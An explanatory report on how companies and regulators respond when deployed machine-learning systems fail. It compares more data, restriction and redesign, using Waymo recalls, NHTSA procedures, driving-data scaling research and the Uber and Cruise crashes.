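# How developers, regulators and the public respond when deployed AI systems fail: more data, restriction or redesign

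## Three ways to respond when a deployed system fails

Machine learning systems derive their behaviour from training on examples, rather than from rules written out by a programmer. They now drive taxis, keep cars in their lane, match faces for police forces, warn nurses about infections and answer questions from the public. All of them make mistakes, and some of the mistakes hurt people. When a system in public use fails, its developer and the authorities that oversee it can respond in roughly three ways. They can gather more examples and retrain it, limit its use, or change how it works.

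More data means collecting or labelling further examples and retraining largely the same system on them. If a transcription service garbles Glaswegian speech, for example, the company might pay a few thousand Glaswegians to read aloud, add the recordings to its training set and retrain. Restriction means limiting where, when, by whom or for what a system may be used, up to full withdrawal. A hospital might switch off a diagnostic tool in its children's ward after learning that the maker tested it only on adults. Redesign means changing a system's logic, sensors, training objective, thresholds or interface, or the role of the people around it. A bank redesigns its fraud detection if it has the software send suspicious payments to a clerk instead of freezing accounts automatically, even if the model stays the same.

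Many fixes fit more than one category. Most detectors produce a score, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold. Changing the threshold is redesign because the system then acts differently on the same input, even though the model is unchanged and no new data is needed. If a photo application stops offering a certain label altogether, that is a restriction, because nobody can use the application for that purpose any more. A filter that inspects each answer and replaces the bad ones with something harmless is redesign. A rollback, in which the developer withdraws a new version and returns to an earlier one, is a restriction on the new version. Retraining on a new objective is redesign because the goal has changed, even though it involves a new training run and often new labels. For example, a news site might have trained its recommender to predict clicks and now train it to predict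 whether readers finish the article. As a rough test, a fix counts as more data if the developer could have made it only by adding examples to the old training set.

A company restricts an automated vehicle by narrowing its operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, hours) in which it has approval to drive itself. Widening the domain again lifts the restriction. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing and simulation, gives the example of a motorway system limited to a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions.

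Who is supposed to be driving also matters. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within its operational design domain, with no human driver needed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5 of the engineering society's scale. When driver assistance misses an obstacle, investigators have to ask why the supervising driver did not catch the miss.

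### One failure, six possible causes

Suppose a company runs 200 driverless shuttles that find pedestrians with a camera and a trained detector. Suppose also that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in ordinary weather and 60 in 1,000 in heavy rain, and that heavy rain accounts for 2 per cent of encounters. The overall detection rate is still about 99.8 per cent, which looks good, but more than half of the misses happen in heavy rain. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* has a similar example, a driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Such errors cluster on particular inputs, and every copy of the model repeats them.

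The company now knows when its detector fails. Why it fails is a separate matter, and there are at least six candidates.

| Cause | How it could produce the missed pedestrian | Response it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Situation missing from the training data | The company filmed in a dry city and has almost no footage of people under umbrellas | More data |
| Wrong rule or objective | Scores drop in rain, and a rule meant to prevent needless braking discards low scores | Redesign |
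| Regression: an update breaks something that worked before | Last month's update improved night driving and made rain worse | Rollback, then a corrected update |
| Sensor limit | Drops on the lens smear the image until no pedestrian is visible in it | Redesign with another sensor |
| Misuse or over-trust by a human | An attendant on board should brake, but stopped watching after months without a miss | Redesign of the attendant's role and warnings |
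| Use outside the intended conditions | The company approved the shuttles for drizzle, and a dispatcher sends them into a storm | Restriction that the software enforces |

The right-hand column reflects the natural hypothesis that the cause of a failure should decide the response. If it holds, responding well depends mostly on diagnosing the failure correctly, and the arguments that follow an accident are fundamentally about facts.

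The cause of a failure can be hard to identify from outside, because a model trained on too few rainy examples and a camera blinded by raindrops produce the same misses. Engineers can show the raw images to people, and if people cannot find the pedestrian either, more labelled footage from the same camera will probably not help. But the causes often occur together. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove at speed into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to a wrong ranking of hazards "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. The first is a fault in the rules and the second a fault in perception, and the table above lists different fixes for them.

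*Planning for Mistakes* raises a more basic objection. It advises engineers to treat a model's error as a starting point that needs no further analysis, because they can rarely trace it to a precise cause, and to build the rest of the system so that a single error does no harm. On this view, redesigning the system around the model is nearly always appropriate, whatever the diagnosis. Retraining is still worthwhile because it makes errors rarer, but nobody should rely on it alone.

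The most important cause of a failure may lie outside the software. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, reexamined the official findings on the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Press coverage focused on the algorithm, which had not identified a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The federal crash investigators emphasized an "inadequate safety culture" in which managers could review their vehicle operators' behavior afterwards but rarely did.

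The same source describes a failure whose cause was clear but which could not be fixed with more data, because the further examples did not yet exist. US regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, 4 of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines. But four cases were too few to change the output of IBM's Watson, a system that recommended treatments.

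### The shuttle in the rain, three times over

If the company chooses more data, it sends out cars with human drivers whenever it rains, pays people to mark the pedestrians in the footage, and retrains the model. The main expense is wages, and the work takes months, partly because the company has to wait for rain. Unless it does something else in the meantime, the shuttles will keep missing 60 of every 1,000 pedestrians in heavy rain. Engineers must also test the new model in dry weather, because retraining can change its behaviour in all conditions and may make it worse there even as it improves in rain. Some combinations, such as a child with a dark umbrella at dusk, may not appear at all in one season. They belong to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter, and the cars would have to drive a very long way to meet them often enough.

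Restriction takes only hours to put in place. The operations desk parks the fleet when the forecast shows heavy rain, which removes more than half of the expected misses. The company needs to know only when the detector fails, so it can act before anyone has settled the cause. The total loss of service is small, but it comes when passengers least want to walk. Some of them will drive themselves instead, and any crashes they have will not appear in the company's figures. Forecasts miss some showers, so a shuttle in mid-route also needs a safe way to stop and let people out. Parking the fleet also means it records no driving in heavy rain, so the company gets no new examples for retraining unless human drivers go out to collect them.

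Redesigns vary widely in time and expense. The simplest is to lower the detection threshold and halve the speed in rain, which might take days to write and some weeks to test. The system then detects more pedestrians, but it also mistakes more wet road signs for pedestrians, which causes more sudden braking and raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Checking the input takes a little more work. *Planning for Mistakes* describes software that notices dark, blurry or low-contrast images, then stops relying on the detector and switches to a slower or simpler mode. If the camera itself is the limitation, the company needs a different kind of sensor, such as radar or a thermal camera, because a second identical camera running the same model would mostly fail at the same moments. New sensors add to the cost of every vehicle, and onboard computers often have little spare capacity, so this change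 could easily take a year.

The company could also use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the vehicle without steering it. This demands attention, and people who receive too many prompts begin to dismiss them. Humans are often poor at monitoring machines, according to the chapter.

A sensible company would probably use several of these responses in sequence. It would park the shuttles today, run them at low speed next month, and lift the speed limit once the retrained model or the new sensor has passed its tests. The practical dispute would then be about how long each stage lasts and who decides when it ends.

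### Who can impose what

Usually only the developer can add training data, restrict the system and redesign it, because it controls the data, the code and, for a robotaxi fleet, the vehicles.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, subject to oversight by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency can order a recall when it finds a safety defect, but the law lets the manufacturer choose between repair, replacement and refund, according to NHTSA's booklet for owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*. The manufacturer largely chooses the type of repair too, because the agency typically defers to it and cannot force a different remedy without holding a hearing, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part III Navigating NHTSA*. NHTSA can therefore require a company to deal with a defect while leaving open whether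 it does so with new training data or new logic.

Licensing bodies work mainly through restriction. A state agency that issues permits for driverless cars can suspend a permit or attach conditions on hours, speeds and districts. It has no access to the model and cannot retrain it, but it can require evidence before reinstating a permit. One form of evidence is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

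Courts become involved late in the process. A manufacturer can challenge a recall order in federal district court, where NHTSA bears the burden of proof, and the Justice Department can sue to compel a recall. Injured people can sue for damages, and a settlement may include changes to the product.

Institutional customers have more power to respond than individual users. A hospital or police force can switch a system off, change who may see its output, or set a different threshold where the vendor allows it, but it normally cannot retrain the model. Individual users can stop using a product and complain. Complaints about vehicles feed an official process; NHTSA received 75,267 of them in 2019, and any person may petition the agency to open an investigation.

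### How a US software recall runs

A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that software has a safety defect. The remedy is often an update sent over the air, so the owner may not have to take the car in for repair. NHTSA's booklet defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Software faults easily meet the second condition because every vehicle on the same version has the same fault. When Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems in 2026 because its cars might drive on into floodwater, it reported that 100 per cent of them had the defect.

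Some recalls begin with a formal investigation, but most don't. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 966 recalls in 2019, compared with 88 formal investigations. Part of the difference is due to informal pressure, as NHTSA staff discuss the evidence with manufacturers, who then often file recalls on their own. In a formal investigation, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, which it tries to finish within eight months, and may then move on to an engineering analysis, with a target of 18 months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. If the company recalls at NHTSA's urging during or after an investigation, the agency records an "influenced recall".

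The manufacturer must file a defect report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect. The report describes the fault, the risk, the affected vehicles and the planned remedy. In the flooding case, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 24 April 2026. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the company's report to 1 May, the fifth working day.

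Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that only restricts where the cars can drive until the final fix is ready. On 20 April, the day of the incident behind the recall, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when there was a risk of flooding. NHTSA accepted the filing and told Waymo to send an amended report once it could describe the final remedy.

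Vehicle owners must get a letter within 60 days of the defect report. If the remedy does not exist by then, they get one letter about the danger and another when the repair is available. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no other owners to notify. The repair can even come before the recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which covers an earlier fault involving stopped school buses, shows that the company had updated every car by 17 November 2025, about three weeks before it filed the recall.

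The amended report describes the final remedy, but in little public detail. In the freeway case, Waymo promised "software improvements" on 17 June 2026 and by 2 July had listed them, including better recognition of construction zones and lower speeds inside them. The form gives the remedy type as "Software". An outsider cannot tell from this whether engineers improved the recognition by adding examples or by changing the logic. More data is therefore the hardest of the three responses to observe, whereas anyone who tries to book a ride can usually see a restriction.

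NHTSA's letter to Waymo requires eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. These reports count how many vehicles received the remedy, not whether it works. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists the company's Autopilot recall as complete for 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8 per cent. NHTSA had doubted since April 2024 that the fix worked, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

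NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether an earlier remedy worked. In a small example that did not involve machine learning, Ford recalled some Maverick pickups in September 2024 because the rear-view camera image could freeze in reverse. Dealers updated the software, but five owners then complained of frozen images and Ford reported further failures, and NHTSA opened a query in October 2026. The agency aims to close these queries within eight months, and they can lead to a wider recall or a changed remedy. They are one of the few official procedures anywhere for checking whether a fix worked after news coverage has ended.

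### What to ask of each case

Testing the hypothesis about causes requires four facts about each case: what failed, who asked for which response, what the developer or the authorities did, and whether the failure recurred. The last is the hardest to establish. If a fleet no longer drives in the rain, for example, the absence of collisions in the rain is not evidence that the detector has improved. It becomes evidence only after the system has operated in the same conditions often enough that the old fault would have appeared if it were still there.

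## How far more driving data reduces failures

The strongest published evidence that more data helps comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. They cut the recordings into 541 million overlapping examples. In each, a model receives five seconds of traffic and predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

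The models work much like the language models behind chatbots, but they predict each road user's next small movement from a fixed list instead of the next word. Their error, called the loss, falls as they assign more probability to the movement that followed. The researchers trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used seven computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest, and looked for the best balance between model size and number of examples for each.

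The lowest loss they could reach fell as the budget grew, along the curve

L = a·Cᵇ + L∞

Here C is the amount of computation, a and b are constants fitted to the results (b is negative), and L∞ is a floor on the loss. The first term is a power law, so every tenfold increase in computation shrinks the loss above the floor by the same factor. The researchers estimate that ten times the computation calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The curve therefore describes the effect of larger models and more data together, and a company that only added data to its existing model should expect a smaller gain.

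For the same amount of computation, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needs significantly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many hours of it to learn the less common situations.

Prediction error is an open-loop measure. It compares a predicted path with a recorded one, so a bad prediction does not affect what happens next. In closed-loop simulation the model drives, other simulated road users can react, and small mistakes can build up. Earlier studies had often found that gains in open-loop tests did not carry over to closed-loop ones. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted their models to follow a route and ran them through 30-second scenarios, in which the models chose a new action ten times a second. The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve, again with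 a floor.

This result supports using more data, with two reservations. First, a scenario counted as failed if the car collided or if it travelled much further, or much less far, than the human driver had, so the count mixes crashes with timid and pushy driving. Second, the researchers caution that their budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance, so the curve can't reliably predict the crash rate of a fleet 100 times larger.

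Later work also finds that more data helps, but with diminishing returns. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Waymo, studied perception, the task of finding objects in sensor data. They trained models of up to about 500 million parameters on 50 million examples. More examples reduced the loss at every model size, but by less and less. They attribute the shrinking gains to the repetitiveness of driving and the quality of the labels, most of which another model had generated. *SimScale* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier research on planners, the part of the system that chooses the car's path.

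How soon the gains from more data level off depends partly on the planner's design. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), planners that output a single best path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. Planners that generate paths by diffusion, which turns random noise into a path step by step, kept improving up to the largest training set tested.

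### Looking for rare events, and making them

Each additional hour of fleet driving records mainly common scenes, so rare events become steadily more expensive to collect, according to *Dash2Sim* (2026). For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's researchers had logs from millions of miles of driving, nearly all of it ordinary. They used hand-written rules and an AI model to pick out difficult scenes, such as construction zones or furniture on the road.

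Choosing driving data carefully can greatly reduce how much is needed. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sorted driving clips into groups and ran small trials to measure how much each group improved a planner's score. They described the gain from n clips as a(1 − e^(−n/τ)), where a is the most a group can contribute and τ sets how quickly the gain levels off. Their method repeatedly takes the next clip from the group with the largest predicted gain. It matched training on the full pool with 42 per cent fewer clips. Because the formula assumes that every group's gain levels off eventually, the experiment is better evidence for choosing clips well than for any particular limit.

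Developers can also create rare examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, took front-camera video of unusual events and generated the side and rear views that a multi-camera driving model needs. They tested one such model in simulated rare events. It collided in 58.8 per cent of them at first, and in 11.1 per cent after further training on 10,000 randomly chosen examples. Adding rare-event footage, whether real or partly generated, brought the rate to zero. But the later rates are multiples of about 5.6 per cent, which suggests about 18 test scenes. If so, the random examples prevented most of the collisions, and the rare footage prevented the remaining two.

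Fully simulated events have a different limit, because somebody must think of them first. This makes simulation much more useful for practising a known hazard thousands of times than for discovering a new one. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 unusual situations from their own driving experience, then dropped those that their simulator could not easily reproduce, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris.

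### The arithmetic of the long tail

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, and a fleet meets each kind once per 10 million miles on average. The chance of not meeting a given kind in the first 10 million miles is e⁻¹, or about 0.368, so about 368 kinds remain unseen. After 50 million miles the chance is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and about 7 kinds remain unseen. If the company can fix a hazard after a single encounter, it will have fixed nearly all of them by then.

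Some real hazards are more common than others. Suppose instead that 250 of the 1,000 kinds occur once per million miles, 250 once per 10 million, 250 once per 100 million and 250 once per billion.

| Miles driven | Kinds unseen, equal rates | Kinds unseen, unequal rates | Average miles between unseen kinds, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 368 | 566 | 85,000 |
| 50 million | 7 | 391 | 520,000 |
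| 500 million | 0 | 153 | 5.9 million |

With unequal rates, the fleet needs about 3.6 billion miles to get down to 7 unseen kinds, roughly 70 times as far as before. The last column is more favorable to the developer, because the remaining kinds are rare and a car meets one of them less and less often. Driving ten times as far, from 50 to 500 million miles, increases the distance between surprises roughly tenfold.

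How far more driving data reduces failures depends on how many kinds of rare event cause them. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical cases in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Surprises are equally frequent in both cases at the start of testing, so a developer can tell the cases apart only by checking whether later surprises mostly repeat earlier ones.

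### What a clean record proves

Fleet mileage also serves as evidence of safety. If a system's true failure rate per trial is p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p after n trials without a failure. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For zero collisions in 18 scenes, the bound is about 17 per cent. Eighteen scenes are therefore too few for the perfect score in the *OpenLongTail* test to rule out a true rate of 11 per cent, the rate achieved with random examples alone.

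In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles by the same method. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

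Such calculations predate driverless taxis. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that RAND's researchers overlooked aerospace work from almost 25 years earlier.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, very close to 275 million. But the formula requires those miles to be free of deaths and assumes that the failure rate stayed the same. Koopman (2025) objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death, but on 50 software versions, with 5.5 million miles on each. If only the current version's miles count, the upper bound on its death rate is about 55 per 100 million miles, or about 50 times the human rate.

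That is too strict in most cases, because successive versions share most of their design and often most of their training data. Miles driven by earlier versions are still some evidence, but how much depends on what the engineers changed and how they tested it. A company that retrains every week learns quickly from its failures, but its driving record also soon becomes outdated.

### Whether edge cases run out

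Koopman thinks that edge cases will never run out. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines them as things that are missing or too rare in the training data, however common they are on the road. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is leaning on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the correct behaviour depends on how they are combined, and the number of combinations is practically infinite.

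His second argument is that retraining on an edge case may not fix it. He cites a session in which a school district tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, without success. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained system turns sensor data into driving decisions. If such a system learns a wrong behavior, he suggests, engineers may struggle to work out which examples would remove it. He also expects artificially generated examples to help somewhat, but not enough.

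Developers with large fleets can reply that the more they drive, the more often they meet rare hazards. A hazard that occurs once per 10 million miles would come up about once in 800 years for a motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year, but about every two weeks for a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week. Successful retraining would then improve every car. Tesla makes a similar case for the data from its customers' cars. A fleet also learns from the traffic around it. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models without the paths of Waymo's own cars, every 10 miles of observing other road users were as useful as 2 to 3 miles of the company's own driving. A model also doesn't have to meet every hazard separately, since one that has learned to brake for a sofa in the road will probably brake for a wardrobe.

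The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Koopman accepts that nobody has to catch every edge case, and asks whether companies can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. The fleet operators' argument is convincing for hazards that recur and can be fixed by retraining, but a growing fleet also meets more hazards. If a fleet drives ten times as far and each mile becomes ten times safer, the number of failures per week stays the same, and the number of news stories might too.

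For now, companies use remote assistance, which Koopman regards as an admission that training alone will not prepare cars for every rare situation. He wants companies to treat it as a safety-critical part of the system, because it works only if the car detects that it needs help. Machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may not request help when it should.

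### What average error leaves out

Koopman also says that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an edge case on which it had too little training. This definition makes almost every failure seem relevant to the case for more data, but it hides other causes. An average error can hide them too.

More data does not fix failures caused by a wrong objective. The models in Waymo's scaling study learn to predict what people do. If most drivers roll slowly through a certain stop sign, a model that does the same has a low loss, and more recordings of those drivers will only make it imitate them more exactly. To get a full stop, engineers must change the objective, add a rule or leave out the bad examples.

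An average can also hide regressions. Suppose an update halves errors on ordinary roads, from 10 to 5 per 10,000 encounters, but raises them in work zones from 10 to 100. If work zones make up 1 per cent of encounters, the average error rate falls by about 40 per cent despite the tenfold rise in work zones. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) deals with forgetting, a related problem in which a driving model loses earlier abilities when engineers train it further on new material. *OpenLongTail* may contain a small example. When Liu and colleagues added a second collection of real rare-event footage to the first, the model's score in work zones rose slightly, but its collision rate at complex intersections went from zero to 12.5 per cent. That increase probably reflects a single collision, so it could be chance.

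More examples of the same kind cannot supply information that a model's inputs leave out. The models in Waymo's scaling study receive a summary of each scene instead of camera images. The summary includes the position, speed and size of each road user, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but not a worker's hand signals. Baniodeh and colleagues name this limited input as one likely reason for the floor in their curve, along with the limited size of the dataset and the overlap between examples. More data might therefore lower the floor somewhat, but lowering it further would require redesigning the system to use richer inputs. Their experiments do not separate the effect of the data from that of the inputs.

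A driving model can score well and still have a weakness. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained models on growing numbers of scenes from Waymo's public dataset. For models that imitate human drivers, performance in simulation improved and then began to level off at about 20,000 scenes. The researchers also examined the models' internal signals for information about where nearby vehicles would go next. With more data, the models learned to disregard distant vehicles, but in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle still appeared too late. Correcting these internal predictions directly, without new driving data, shifted the models' plans towards safer paths.

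## Uber and Cruise: fleets suspended after crashes

In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Both companies took their cars off the road, state officials suspended their permission to operate them, and engineers redesigned the software. Even so, Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

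### Tempe, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order changes. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concerns a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system it was still developing. The car was following a mapped test route at night, on a dry road with street lighting. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

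| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for her | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
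| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds and car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

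The car lost a little speed near the end mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The radar detected her about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It calculated an object's path from its past positions and the typical goal of objects of its type, but it disregarded the past positions whenever it changed the object's type. For instance, she was still walking across the road 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software relabeled her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay still. A tenth of a second later, it predicted that she would ride along the next lane, as bicycles in a lane usually do.

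Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman the car hit as one.

When the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though hitting someone at a lower speed does less harm.

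Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have made little difference, because Uber had also capped the strength of automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact under those caps, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the build-up limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

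The Volvo came from the factory with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

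The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start trying to prevent the crash. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so it could run more cars.

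### What more data could have fixed

More data could most clearly have improved the detector's labels. With more examples of people pushing bicycles at night, it might have labelled the pedestrian correctly and consistently. The software would then have kept her past positions and could have predicted that she would cross, which might have been enough to save her. But the NTSB points out that every such system will sometimes mislabel things, and that Uber should have planned for this.

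The loss of tracking history and the missing goal both came from rules in the program, which no number of examples would have changed. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between junctions. Uber had used motorised dummies to train operators for this, but it had not prepared the software for it.

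More data could have helped indirectly with the delay before braking, because a better detector raises fewer false alarms and Uber might then have been willing to drop the delay. But more data would not have helped with the factory braking, which needed different radar frequencies and a rule for deciding which system had priority.

Retraining the car to be more reliable might have made the operator even less attentive. Research cited by the NTSB finds that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. Uber already had evidence that some operators were inattentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation.

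### Nine months off the road

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor had the state suspend the company's permission to test. Both restrictions came before anyone had established the cause.

Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, after a redesign. The software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even if that would only soften an impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Uber also put a second person back in each car and set up a separate safety department. A new camera in the car sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

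Uber simulated the crash again with software from September 2018. This version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on the crash its engineers had studied most closely. Uber also reported that dropping the delay had not led to more false alarms. But by then it was restricting its cars to 25 mph, and in November 2019 they were still driving only a one-mile loop near its headquarters, where the old faults had little chance to reappear.

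Arizona restricted only Uber and did not change its testing rules, so twenty months after the crash other developers could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the applications. It also asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. Pennsylvania had already issued guidance asking developers who wanted to test above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a single operator extra training. Its officials said the crash had influenced the guidance.

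The NTSB also wanted NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments, which NHTSA would then evaluate. Only 16 companies had submitted assessments voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024.

In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Only she was prosecuted, although the NTSB had attributed her distraction partly to Uber's poor supervision.

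### Twenty feet in San Francisco

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in the state.

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023 a woman was crossing the street against a red light when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. A driverless Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane. Its software had predicted the paths of both the woman and the Nissan, but only to check whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would collide with each other. About two seconds after the Nissan hit her, the woman landed in front of the Cruise car, which had sped up slightly. The car began to brake half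 a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Cruise wrote in its statement on the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision may not have been avoidable, and listed the software's failure to anticipate her fall as a contributing factor. By Exponent's figures, the car could have avoided her if it had commanded braking when she landed. It therefore had about two seconds to react after the Nissan hit her, which is a long time for a computer, though a person may need more.

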